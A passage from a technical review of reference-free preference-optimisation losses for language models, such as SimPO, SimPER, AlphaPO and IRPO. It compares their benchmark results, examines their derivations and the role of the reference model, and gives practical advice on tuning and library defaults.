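| Mistral-Base | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 32.1 | 37.8 |
| Llama-3-Base | 22.0 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 44.7 | 48.5 |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-Base scored 51.0 per cent with SimPER and 31.5 with SimPO. Length normalisation mattered here too, since without it the same model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 62.6 to 46.9. Adding a reference model lowered most scores, including the one on GSM8K, which fell to 45.2.

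The comparison calls for some caution. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues write that they tuned every baseline thoroughly, but their SimPO and DPO win rates on the two Mistral models exactly match those Meng and colleagues had published. In a separate table, SimPO and DPO on Mistral-Instruct have identical scores on four of the ten tasks, which looks like a copying error. The theoretical argument for SimPER is that it approximately minimises the total variation distance (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the policy and the distribution of chosen answers. The proof leaves out length normalisation, although the experiments show that the method depends on it.

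Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, keep the SimPO loss but change the shape of the reward:

r(x, y) = β (1 − p^(−α)) / α

As α approaches zero, this reward becomes β log p, which is SimPO's reward. At α = −1 it is β(p − 1), which is linear in p, the quantity that SimPER uses. The slope of the reward with respect to average log-likelihood is β p^(−α), so a positive α gives more weight to answers that are unlikely under the policy, and a negative α gives them less. Gupta and colleagues introduced α to control likelihood displacement, the fall in the probability of chosen answers during training.

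Gupta and colleagues report that AlphaPO improves on SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate by a relative 7 to 10 per cent for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A relative gain of 10 per cent on a win rate of 32 is about 3 points. For Gemma-2-9B they claim only that the method is competitive. AlphaPO has one more constant to tune than SimPO, α. A search that includes values of α near zero should at least match SimPO on the benchmark used for selection, so we should expect some gain on that benchmark. Gupta and colleagues note that researchers commonly select SimPO models by their AlpacaEval 2 win rate.

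Using a single margin for the whole dataset is another limitation. Meng and colleagues found that increasing γ flattened the distribution of rewards and could eventually make the model degenerate. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) presents γ-PO, which gives each pair its own margin. A larger margin increases a pair's gradient weight, so the margins determine which pairs influence training most. For the worked pair, raising γ from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the weight from 0.67 to 0.85.

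Applying γ-PO to SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 34.1 to 39.0 per cent on Qwen2.5-Instruct and from 29.3 to 31.2 per cent on Mistral-Instruct. The 6.5 per cent gain that the paper reports for Mistral-Instruct is relative, and equals 1.9 percentage points. Meng and colleagues had published 32.1 per cent for plain SimPO on Mistral-Instruct, which is higher than the score with γ-PO. Differences in set-up may explain this, but their effect would then be at least as large as the gain from γ-PO on this model.

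*ConfPO* uses the policy's own confidence to select the tokens it treats as critical to the preference, and only those tokens count in the loss. The selection needs no extra model, since the policy has already computed the token probabilities.

### The worked pair under each loss

The example pair from the previous section starts with average log-likelihoods of −0.9 for the chosen answer (20 tokens) and −0.8 for the rejected one (10 tokens). After training, the averages are −0.6 and −1.1, as in that section.

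The table gives the value of each loss's preference term and the total weight with which it raises the chosen answer's average log-likelihood and lowers the rejected one's. CPO uses β = 0.1, as in the DPO example. SimPO and AlphaPO both use β = 2 and γ = 1, and AlphaPO also uses α = 1. The ORPO figures leave out the factor λ.

| Loss | Value before | Weights before (chosen / rejected) | Value after | Weights after (chosen / rejected) |
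|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 0.10 | 1 / 1 | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| SLiC-HF | 11 | 20 / 10 | 2 | 20 / 10 |
| CPO | 1.31 | 1.46 / 0.73 | 0.74 | 1.05 / 0.52 |
| ORPO | 0.78 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.64 / 0.44 |
| SimPO | 1.46 | 1.54 / 1.54 | 0.69 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| AlphaPO | 1.68 | 4.00 / 3.62 | 0.23 | 0.74 / 1.22 |
| SimPER | 0.04 | 0.41 / 0.45 | −0.22 | 0.55 / 0.33 |

Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient, so the absolute sizes of the weights matter less than how they change. RRHF stops correcting the pair as soon as the order is right, while SLiC-HF continues at full strength because the rejected answer still has the higher sum. CPO also uses sums and, like DPO, gives the longer answer twice the weight.

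AlphaPO with α = 1 starts with a strong correction and then reduces it much faster than SimPO. SimPER, by contrast, weights each answer by its own p. The push against a rejected answer therefore fades as the answer becomes unlikely, which keeps training from driving its probability down without limit. But a chosen answer with a low p also gets little weight. At p = 0.1 the weight is only 0.1, however badly the policy ranks the pair.

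Three of these losses, RRHF, CPO and ORPO, also have a supervised term that directly raises the likelihood of the chosen answer. As published, RRHF and CPO sum this term over tokens, which gives it a weight of 20 on this pair, compared with 1 or 1.46 for the preference term. An implementation that averages over tokens would reduce that weight to 1. In ORPO with λ = 0.1, the preference term has a weight of 0.09 on the chosen answer and an averaged supervised term has a weight of 1, so ORPO is mostly supervised fine-tuning with a mild correction.

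### Comparisons under equal tuning

Each of these papers reports that its own method performs best, usually against baselines that received a different amount of tuning. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight losses using the same procedure, with one supervised stage followed by preference training over at least six values of β and, in most cases, three or four learning rates. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

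Four of the losses (DPO, SimPO, ORPO and IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss) are pairwise, meaning they depend on the gap between the two answers' scores. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) are pointwise and push each answer's score up or down separately. The mathematics tests also included AlphaPO in its pairwise form.

The summary column gives win rates (%) against reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. The last two columns give average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks, which are scored without a judge.

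| Loss | Type | Summaries, Llama 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Maths, Qwen 7B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| AlphaPO | Pairwise | – | – | 29.5 | 31.6 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
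| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

Most of the differences among the pairwise losses disappear after tuning. SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard, but each score has a confidence interval of about 2 points either way. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning "all methods perform similarly or worse than DPO", which is fair only if one ignores leads of this size. DPO's best β on the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.003, far below the 0.1 in this report's examples, so a search that left out such small values could easily have made DPO look weaker than it is.

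On mathematics, SimPO scores lowest among the pairwise losses at both model sizes. It trails DPO by 1.3 points, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.4 points or less. But its best β was 20, the largest value tried, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap. AlphaPO's advantage over SimPO is 0.5 points at 7 billion parameters and 0.1 at 14 billion, much smaller than its original results on chat benchmarks would suggest.

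The evidence for a difference between pairwise and pointwise losses is stronger. On Llama 8B and on Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on both chat benchmarks. There are 70 ways to choose four losses from eight, so if the grouping made no difference, the four pairwise losses would have a 1 in 70 chance of taking the top four places in a given ranking. The gap is absent on the easy summarising task and unclear on the small chat model.

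Gorbatovski and colleagues think that pointwise losses waste capacity. Some prompts have high scores for all their answers, and a pointwise loss uses capacity to remove this bias even though it doesn't affect how the answers rank. They tested the idea on a toy network with one to eight hidden units. All the losses ranked answers equally well when the data had no such bias. With bias, the pairwise losses ranked them better at around three units, and the difference disappeared above four.

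SimPER is pointwise by this definition because its loss has a separate term for each answer. Its published gains over SimPO therefore don't fit the pattern, but the shared comparison did not include it. The comparison also left out RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO, γ-PO and ConfPO, so the evidence for those losses comes from their own papers.

ORPO did well only after two changes. Llama 8B trained with the original single-stage ORPO loss scored 14.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. When Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the supervised term into a separate stage, the score rose to 24.1 per cent, compared with 23.4 for DPO. Adding a reward scale β gave a further 3.5 points in their larger set-up. The version in the table therefore lacks the single-stage training that was ORPO's main attraction.

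### Choosing a loss

The shared comparison suggests tuning a familiar pairwise loss before trying a new one. DPO is a reasonable starting point if there is enough memory for a reference model, especially if supervised data is scarce, because DPO and IPO did better than the reference-free losses when the supervised stage used only 1 to 5 per cent of its data. Among the reference-free losses, SimPO has the most independent testing. Claims that its successors beat it by a few points need a fresh SimPO baseline, tuned with as many runs as the successor.

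The preference data may be enough to choose a loss before comparing benchmark results. Losses that use summed likelihoods are risky when chosen and rejected answers differ much in length. A supervised term helps only if the chosen answers are worth imitating, because it raises their likelihood even when they were only slightly better than the rejected ones.

| Loss | What it needs besides labelled answers | When it is the reasonable choice |
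|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Ideally several ranked answers per prompt; no constants in the loss | Ranked lists from several sources, and a need for simple code |
| SLiC-HF | δ, λ and a target text | Pairs from the model's own samples, with answers of similar length |
| CPO | β, and chosen answers good enough to copy | Translation and similar tasks, where length varies little |
| ORPO, single-stage | λ | No budget for a separate supervised stage |
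| ORPO, two-stage | β and a supervised model | An alternative to SimPO where a search over γ is too costly |
| SimPO | β, γ and a supervised model | The default without a reference model, given enough runs to tune both constants |
| SimPER | A supervised model; no constants in the loss | Very few training runs, with SimPO as a check if possible |
| AlphaPO | β, γ, α and a supervised model | A tuned SimPO run in which chosen answers lose too much probability |
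| γ-PO on SimPO | A rule that sets each pair's margin | An addition to a tuned SimPO run, when one margin suits the data badly |
| ConfPO | A rule that selects tokens by the policy's confidence | An experiment on data where a few tokens decide the preference |

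## What the reference model does and what is lost without it

Tuned DPO and tuned SimPO scored close together in the shared comparison, so benchmark results alone aren't enough to decide whether to drop the reference model. Without it, SimPO uses the same margin for every pair, whereas DPO's margin varies. SimPO also has no penalty for distance from the original model, which is part of the objective DPO is derived from. Whether this matters depends on how good the original model is and on whether the policy trains on fixed answers or on new ones it generates during the run.

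### Reward plus entropy

Çağatan and Akgün derive a reference-free loss by the same steps as DPO, starting from a different objective. In place of the KL penalty they put a bonus for entropy, H(π), which is the average of −log π(y|x) over the answers that the policy generates. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. The objective is

average r(x, y) + α H(π)

where α sets the size of the bonus. For any given reward, the policy that maximises this objective is

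π_opt(y|x) = exp( r(x, y) / α ) / Z(x)

DPO's formula has the same form with an extra factor, π_ref(y|x). Here too, Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = α log π_opt(y|x) + α log Z(x)

As in DPO, the term with Z(x) cancels between the two answers of a pair, which leaves the loss

−log σ( α log π(y⁺|x) − α log π(y⁻|x) )

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) had already proved this equivalence in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, as Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge. The loss uses summed log-likelihoods and is the same as CPO's preference term. To turn it into SimPO, Çağatan and Akgün replace α with β/|y| and subtract γ.

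The first of these changes breaks the derivation. With β/|y| in place of α, the last term of the reward becomes (β/|y|) log Z(x), which differs between answers of different lengths and so does not cancel. For the worked pair, with 20 and 10 tokens and β = 2, the difference between the two rewards includes −0.1 × log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x), and its logarithm can be large. Çağatan and Akgün say that normalisation and the margin do not follow from the derivation, and call them "post-hoc empirical modifications". Their formal proofs cover only the loss without these modifications.

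One can repair the step for length by normalising the entropy bonus from the start. If each answer contributes −(β/|y|) log π(y|x) to the bonus, maximising the objective gives

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) · ( log π_opt(y|x) + 1 ) + λ(x)

where λ(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. What remains is SimPO's reward gap plus β/|y⁺| − β/|y⁻|, which is −0.1 for the worked pair and close to zero for answers of several hundred tokens. The margin still has no justification from this argument.

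The plain entropy objective also shows why a reference-free loss needs some correction for length. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible answers by the vocabulary size, here 50,257. Unless the reward falls by about 10.8α (α ln 50,257) per token, the policy that maximises the objective puts most of its probability on the longest answers it can produce.

### A uniform reference and a fixed margin

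SimPO can also be read as a form of DPO whose reference model picks every token uniformly at random. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes this reading and says that γ is β times the difference between the uniform model's log-likelihoods for the two answers. The reading holds once DPO has length normalisation, but the claim about γ doesn't.

A uniform model gives each token a log-probability of −log 50,257, or −10.8. In ordinary DPO with β = 0.1, this reference would give the worked pair a margin of −10.8, because the chosen answer is 10 tokens longer. With length normalisation, every answer averages −10.8 per token, so the reference terms cancel and the margin is zero. SimPO is therefore length-normalised DPO with a uniform reference, plus a separate constant γ. Wu and colleagues explain the non-zero margin by the fact that a reward model selected the winning answers, but this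 selection changes only the labels, not the probabilities under a uniform model.

A real reference model makes DPO's margin vary by pair, and as Gupta and colleagues note, it does the same when added to SimPO's reward:

γ_pair = γ + (β/|y⁺|) log π_ref(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π_ref(y⁻|x)

In the worked pair, the reference model's average log-likelihoods are −1.1 for the chosen answer and −0.9 for the rejected one. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the margin is 1 − 2.2 + 1.8 = 0.6. If the two averages were swapped, it would be 1.4. The reference therefore changes the target from an absolute gap between the chosen and rejected averages to a relative one. SimPO's loss falls to 0.69 when the trained model's gap reaches 0.5 nats, but with a reference the gap must be 0.5 nats larger than the reference model's.

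SimPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the original model ranks wrongly, with a gradient weight of 0.77 on the worked pair compared with 0.69. This helps if the labels on those pairs are right but increases the damage from wrong ones. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that a reference gives small margins to easy pairs and large margins to hard ones. But if an easy pair is one that the reference already ranks correctly, the formula gives easy pairs the larger margins.

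It is unclear how much useful information these margins contain. Wu and colleagues tracked the reference model's log-likelihood gap between chosen and rejected answers during training and found that it fluctuated randomly, which suggests that the reference model's likelihoods barely distinguish the two. They also tested two versions of SimPO, one with an added margin that increased with the reference model's preference for the chosen answer and one with a margin that decreased with it. On Llama-3-Instruct, both versions scored 56.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), compared with 55.6 for SimPO. If the reference model's ranking carried a useful signal, reversing it should have lowered the score.

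Their own method, AlphaDPO, computes the margin from how far the policy has already separated the pair relative to the reference, and it reached 58.7 per cent. But in an independent comparison, *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that AlphaDPO beat SimPO in only one of four settings.

Çağatan and Akgün examined the same log-likelihood gap while training Pythia 1B, a small open model, with DPO. The gap stayed within a narrow range, and they conclude that in offline training a reference may do little more than supply a bounded margin. However, they plotted batch averages, which hide most of the variation between pairs.

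### Online training with an entropy bonus

Offline training uses a fixed set of answers. In online training the policy keeps generating new ones, and a reward model scores them. Çağatan and Akgün tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty in the online case. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO. GPT-4o-mini compared the results with reference summaries. The two kinds of run maximised

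- with a KL penalty: r(x, y) − β ( log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) )
- with an entropy bonus: r(x, y) − (β/|y|) log π(y|x)

They tried six entropy coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5 and several learning rates, and ran more than 40 configurations, each with one random seed.

| Model | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Stable when well tuned | Overoptimises | Stable at 10⁻⁷, and better than the supervised model |
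| Pythia 2.8B | Stable and effective | Overoptimises | Overoptimises at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸, with no gain over the supervised model |
| Pythia 6.9B | Stable, with little movement from the reference | Overoptimises | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |

The entropy bonus didn't keep training stable, even in the stable runs. Pythia 1B did about as well at 10⁻⁷ with the coefficient set to zero. The bonus shrank during stable runs and grew in runs that overoptimised.

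Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to a restoring force that the KL penalty has and the entropy bonus lacks. Suppose the policy gives two 50-token summaries the same log-likelihood of −40. The first is ordinary English, with a log-likelihood of −45 under the reference model. The second is a jumble of phrases that scores well with the reward model but has a log-likelihood of −140 under the reference. With β = 0.05, the value used in the KL runs, the penalty subtracts 0.25 from the first summary's reward and 5 from the second's. The entropy bonus depends only on the policy's log-likelihood. At a coefficient of 0.5, it adds 0.4 to both rewards, so it doesn't favour the ordinary summary over the jumble.

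The KL penalty therefore grows as the policy drifts from ordinary text, whereas the entropy bonus grows whenever the policy's answers become less probable, even if they also become worse. In line with this, the KL divergence between successive versions of the policy stayed bounded in the KL runs and kept increasing in the entropy runs. Even when Çağatan and Akgün tightened the limit on each update from 0.2 to 0.0001 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the drift increased until the model overoptimised.

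They also flipped the sign of the bonus, so that the reward contains +(β/|y|) log π(y|x) and favours answers that are already likely under the policy. (A later section covers work that uses entropy minimisation as the only reward.) Pythia 1B now trained stably at 10⁻⁶ with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1, and at 0.05 its win rate was competitive with the KL runs. On Pythia 2.8B no coefficient gave a stable improvement. Small values stalled learning and values of 0.1 or more led to overoptimisation, whereas on the 1B model it was coefficients of 0.2 and above that stalled learning.

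Çağatan and Akgün take the 1B result as evidence that the entropy bonus contributes to the instability. But they describe that model's training as too unconstrained even with a small entropy penalty (a flipped coefficient of 0.01), so it would probably fail at this learning rate without any entropy term. The test is stronger evidence that penalising entropy can restrain a small model than that rewarding entropy causes the failure.

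The two penalties also differ in strength, which complicates the comparison. Çağatan and Akgün write that the runs differ only in whether the added term refers to an external model, but only the entropy term is normalised by length. For a 50-token summary, the largest entropy coefficient gives the log-likelihood a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.05 in the KL runs. A larger entropy bonus would hardly have helped, given the direction in which it pushes, but part of the difference in results may be due to the entropy term being weaker.

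Because the runs used single seeds, chance could partly explain why the 2.8-billion-parameter model did worse than both the smaller and the larger one. Chance is a less likely explanation for the failure at 10⁻⁶, which occurred at all three sizes. These runs used a separate reward model throughout, so they don't show what happens when trainers repeatedly collect fresh preference pairs from the policy and apply SimPO to them. Çağatan and Akgün also tried a second dataset, of Anthropic dialogues, but abandoned it because they could not reproduce the DPO baseline.

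### Offline training without a reference

SimPO itself can fail in a similar way offline. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B on fixed pairs from the same summarisation data. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is known to suit DPO, SimPO overoptimised at every margin they tried, from 0 to 2. The log-likelihoods of the answers fell to extreme values, and larger margins made this worse. SimPO performed much better at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ with margins from 0 to 1, and they describe it as a strong method in that range.

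A fivefold lower learning rate is a minor drawback, and SimPO doesn't always need one, since one of its published configurations for Llama 3 uses a higher rate than DPO. Çağatan and Akgün think a weak model on an easy task overoptimises sooner, which would explain why the problem appears with Pythia 1B and not in the original SimPO experiments.

Training on fixed data limits the damage from removing the reference model. Unlike in online training, the policy can't earn a higher reward by finding new text that exploits a faulty reward model, because the loss only scores answers in the dataset. The SimPO loss also has a weaker effect on each pair as the gap between the two answers' rewards widens, whereas training to maximise a reward model's score has no comparable point at which the effect fades.

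Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's KL divergence from the original model stayed reasonably small even without a penalty. They attribute this to a small learning rate, preference data from many domains, and the ability of large models to learn from new data without forgetting. A larger β reduced the divergence further, though the effect was stronger in DPO. They measured the divergence on chosen answers from a held-out set, not on text generated by the policy, so they could have missed drift in its outputs. They saw no collapse in properly tuned runs but warn that, without explicit regularisation, a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

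### When a weak reference holds the policy back

The argument for dropping the reference is that it ties the policy to the model that training is meant to improve. Liu and colleagues tested how strong this constraint should be. They used DPO on UltraFeedback to train two supervised models of 7 billion parameters, one from the Mistral family and one called Tulu 2. The scores are length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

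| β | Mistral | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output |

Both models did best with β slightly below the usual 0.1, which holds them less closely to the reference model, and both got worse when β was lowered a little further. As β fell, a small set of tokens accounted for more and more of the change. The token that ends an answer lost the most probability among common tokens, and outputs grew longer. A penalty on whole answers evidently doesn't prevent extreme changes to single tokens, so keeping a reference model doesn't guarantee stability either.

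Liu and colleagues then removed the reference altogether and used β times the summed log-likelihood as the reward, which gives the loss from the entropy derivation. The Mistral model trained this way had a best score of 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and its answers averaged 745 tokens instead of 359. It ranked 70 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 61 per cent for the DPO model, but still wrote worse answers.

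The best β for this loss was 100. Liu and colleagues suggest that the higher entropy helps to prevent degeneration. A simpler explanation is that such a large β makes the loss behave like a hinge loss, so the policy moves little further than it must to fit the labels. Once the chosen answer's log-likelihood is 0.1 higher than the rejected one's, the gradient weight is about 0.00005, and training on that pair practically stops.

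This experiment is evidence against removing the reference without replacing it. It provides little evidence about SimPO, whose length normalisation addresses the most obvious symptom. Liu and colleagues also compared DPO with ORPO, which scored 14.7 in a similar set-up. That is higher than the published DPO model with β = 0.1 (13.42) but lower than DPO with β = 0.01. A trainer who finds DPO too restrictive should therefore lower β before concluding that the reference must be removed.

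Switching to a better reference can help more than loosening the constraint to the original one, if the new reference suits the policy. When Liu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B as the reference for their Mistral model, the score rose from 16.25 to 20.25. The best β was then 1.0, a hundred times larger than with the original reference, so the model did best when kept close to the new one. Llama 3 70B is a much stronger model, but using it as the reference gave the Mistral model a score of only 15.37. Llama 3 70B was the better reference for Tulu 2, which descends from Llama 2. It raised Tulu 2's score from 10.46 to 11.17, while the Mistral reference lowered it to 7.85, below the score without any preference training.

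Liu and colleagues infer that the reference must be similar to the policy, through a shared base model or similar training data, but four combinations of models are weak evidence for a general rule. The instruction-tuned Mistral scored 20.55 by itself, so the policy came close to its new reference's score without exceeding it, and part of the gain may come from imitating the reference.

*IRPO* takes this idea further and regularises towards the source of the chosen answers, on the assumption that this source is usually better than the original model. The objective of Jang and colleagues penalises KL divergence from that source and lowers the reward of answers that the source of the rejected answers would be likely to produce. Neither source is available as a model. The derivation needs only the ratio of their probabilities, however, and a classifier can estimate it. If d(x, y) is the classifier's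 probability that an answer belongs to the chosen set, the loss is DPO-like, with no reference model and the margin

β log[ d(x, y⁺) / (1 − d(x, y⁺)) ] − β log[ d(x, y⁻) / (1 − d(x, y⁻)) ]

With β = 0.1 and classifier outputs of 0.8 and 0.3, the margin is 0.22. The margin is larger when the classifier separates the two answers clearly and zero when it scores them equally. The length-normalised version divides each term by the answer's length and uses the resulting margin in place of SimPO's constant γ. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2, all from Jang and colleagues. The second Llama setting uses pairs labelled by a stronger reward model.

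| Setting | DPO | SimPO | IRPO | IRPO, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Instruct | 39.0 | 43.5 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, stronger labels | 46.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 52.3 |
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 21.8 | 12.9 | 17.8 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 25.4 | 32.8 | 28.1 | 28.0 |

Length-normalised IRPO beats DPO in all four settings, which fits the claim that the original model is a poor anchor. It beats SimPO in only one, so a learned margin for each pair shows no general advantage over a tuned constant. One reason may be that dividing by length makes the margin very small. It is 0.02 with the same classifier outputs, β = 2 and 200-token answers. IRPO avoids tuning γ but needs a second network, which in the Mistral runs started from the same 7-billion-parameter model as the policy. This removes much of the practical benefit of having no reference model.

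### Deciding whether to keep the reference

The usual practical argument for dropping the reference model is that it saves memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, puts the saving at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a model of 70 billion parameters, or one to two bytes per parameter. This overstates the benefit for offline training, where, as noted earlier, a trainer can run the reference passes separately. That isn't possible in online training, because the reference has to score each new answer as the policy produces it. The saving is therefore most valuable in online training, where the Pythia experiments also give the strongest reason to keep the reference.

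For offline training on fixed pairs, dropping the reference is reasonable if there is time to tune the learning rate and the margin. The case for dropping it is stronger when the original model is weak and the chosen answers come from better models. Meng and colleagues found that loosening DPO's constraint to stay near the reference helped on Mistral-Base, whereas in some settings, such as Llama-3-Instruct, a β as large as 10 worked better. If a stronger model from the same family is available, it is worth trying that model as DPO's reference first.

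Online training against a learned reward model should keep the KL penalty until someone shows a substitute that works across model sizes. An entropy bonus is not an adequate substitute, and a low learning rate alone was not enough for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The original model is still useful for monitoring a SimPO run, even though the loss does not use it. Scoring a sample of the policy's own answers with the original model at each checkpoint takes little compute and reveals drift that the SimPO loss cannot measure.

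## Setting up a training run and judging the result

A SimPO run needs a starting model, a set of preference pairs and values for β, γ and the learning rate. Training is short, with one pass over about 60,000 pairs in batches of 128 taking roughly 470 steps. Most of the work goes into making the pairs, tuning the constants and finding out whether the trained model is better.

### The starting model

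Meng and colleagues made their Base models by fine-tuning the pretrained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for one epoch on UltraChat-200k, a public dialogue dataset, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The Instruct models, which Mistral and Meta had instruction-tuned, are stronger, but it is unclear whether they had already been through preference training.

The starting model can matter more than the loss. Llama-3-Instruct scores 26.0 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) before any further training, while Llama-3-Base reaches only 22.0 per cent after SimPO. Someone who wants a good chat model should start from the best instruction-tuned model. A Base model is more useful for comparing losses, because its whole training history is known. A strong instruction-tuned model can also lose more of its existing ability during preference training, as the mathematics scores below show.

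### Making the pairs

The simplest source of pairs is an existing dataset such as UltraFeedback, in which other models wrote the answers. Another option is to use the starting model's own answers, which makes the training text closer to what the policy writes. For the Instruct settings, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model at a temperature of 0.8, and the reward model PairRM picked the best and worst. They sampled only once, before training, so the answers still become less like the policy's own as it changes.

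With 60,000 prompts, this procedure requires generating and scoring 300,000 answers. Keeping the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt gives pairs with a clear difference in score, but it also selects for the reward model's mistakes. For example, if the reward model scores long answers too highly, the top answer of the five will often be a long one.

The choice of reward model made a large difference. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with the stronger ArmoRM on Llama-3-Instruct, DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3 to 48.2 per cent. With the PairRM labels, switching from DPO to SimPO had raised the win rate by only 4.4 points. SimPO's win rate rose from 44.7 to 53.7 per cent with the ArmoRM labels, but the team also changed β and γ, so the labels may not account for all of that increase.

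The lengths of the pairs are worth checking before training, because if chosen and rejected answers differ greatly in average length, the policy learns about length as well as quality. The published runs limited each prompt and its answer to a combined 2,048 tokens. If many chosen answers exceed the limit, the policy trains on truncated text with no example of where to stop.

### Choosing β, γ and the learning rate

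The best settings Meng and colleagues found differ considerably between models. The last column gives the target gap in average log-likelihood, and the last row is the run with ArmoRM labels.

| Setting | β | γ | Learning rate | γ/β (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.80 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.50 |
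| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, stronger labels | 10 | 3.0 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.30 |

All five runs lasted one epoch and used the Adam optimiser with a batch size of 128. The learning rate rose over the first 10 per cent of steps and then fell along a cosine curve. Meng and colleagues had tried batch sizes of 32 and 64 and runs of two or three epochs, and found that a batch size of 128 and one epoch generally worked best for every method.

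Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5. However, two of their four original settings use a γ outside that range, and the later run with β = 10 scored higher than all four. Several of the best values also lie at the edge of the search. For example, the values of γ for the two Mistral models are the largest and smallest tried, so a wider search might have improved the results.

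The learning rate is worth tuning first, because a model trained at 10⁻⁵, ten times the largest value in the table, can end up writing incoherent or endlessly repetitive text. A small search could try learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁷, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ with γ/β fixed at 0.3, then two or three other ratios at the best rate. The ratio is easier to search over than γ because it keeps the same meaning when β changes.

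The size of the hyperparameter search also affects how far one can trust the comparison with DPO. Meng and colleagues listed two values of β, six of γ and four learning rates for SimPO, or 48 combinations. For DPO they listed three values of β and the same four learning rates, or 12 combinations. Their smallest β for DPO was 0.01, and later work has sometimes found that the best value is lower.

### Library defaults

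Most people train with a library instead of writing the loss themselves, and the default settings can differ from those in the SimPO paper. TRL, Hugging Face's widely used library for this kind of training, offers SimPO as an option of its CPO trainer. To train with SimPO alone, the user has to set `loss_type="simpo"` and `cpo_alpha=0.0`, as Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer* explains. The second setting switches off CPO's supervised term, which otherwise has a weight of 1. ModelScope's ms-swift library also adds this term to SimPO by default, and users remove it the same way.

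| Source | β | γ | Supervised term by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO paper, main runs | 2.0–2.5 | 0.3–1.6 | No |
| TRL (December 2024) | 0.1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| ms-swift | 2.0 | 1.0 | Yes |

TRL's values of β and γ are poorly suited to SimPO. Together they set a target of 5 nats per token, at which a typical token of the chosen answer is 148 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one. No ordinary pair will come close to that target, so the gradient weight hardly changes during training. On the worked pair, with averages of −0.9 and −0.8, the weight is 0.62. If the chosen answer later leads by 2 nats, the weight is still 0.57, whereas with β = 2 and γ = 1 it would be 0.05. The loss therefore keeps widening the gap between the answers in pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin. PyTorch's training library, torchtune, avoids this with a default β of 2.0 for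 SimPO.

Other TRL defaults also differ from the published recipe, including three epochs instead of one, no warm-up period and a batch size of 8 per processor. On eight processors this gives a batch of 64, so the user has to accumulate gradients over two steps to reach the recipe's 128.

### What to log

With SimPO switched on, the metrics that Hugging Face lists correspond to the quantities in the loss:

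- `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected` are the average log-likelihoods multiplied by β
- `rewards/margins` is the difference between them
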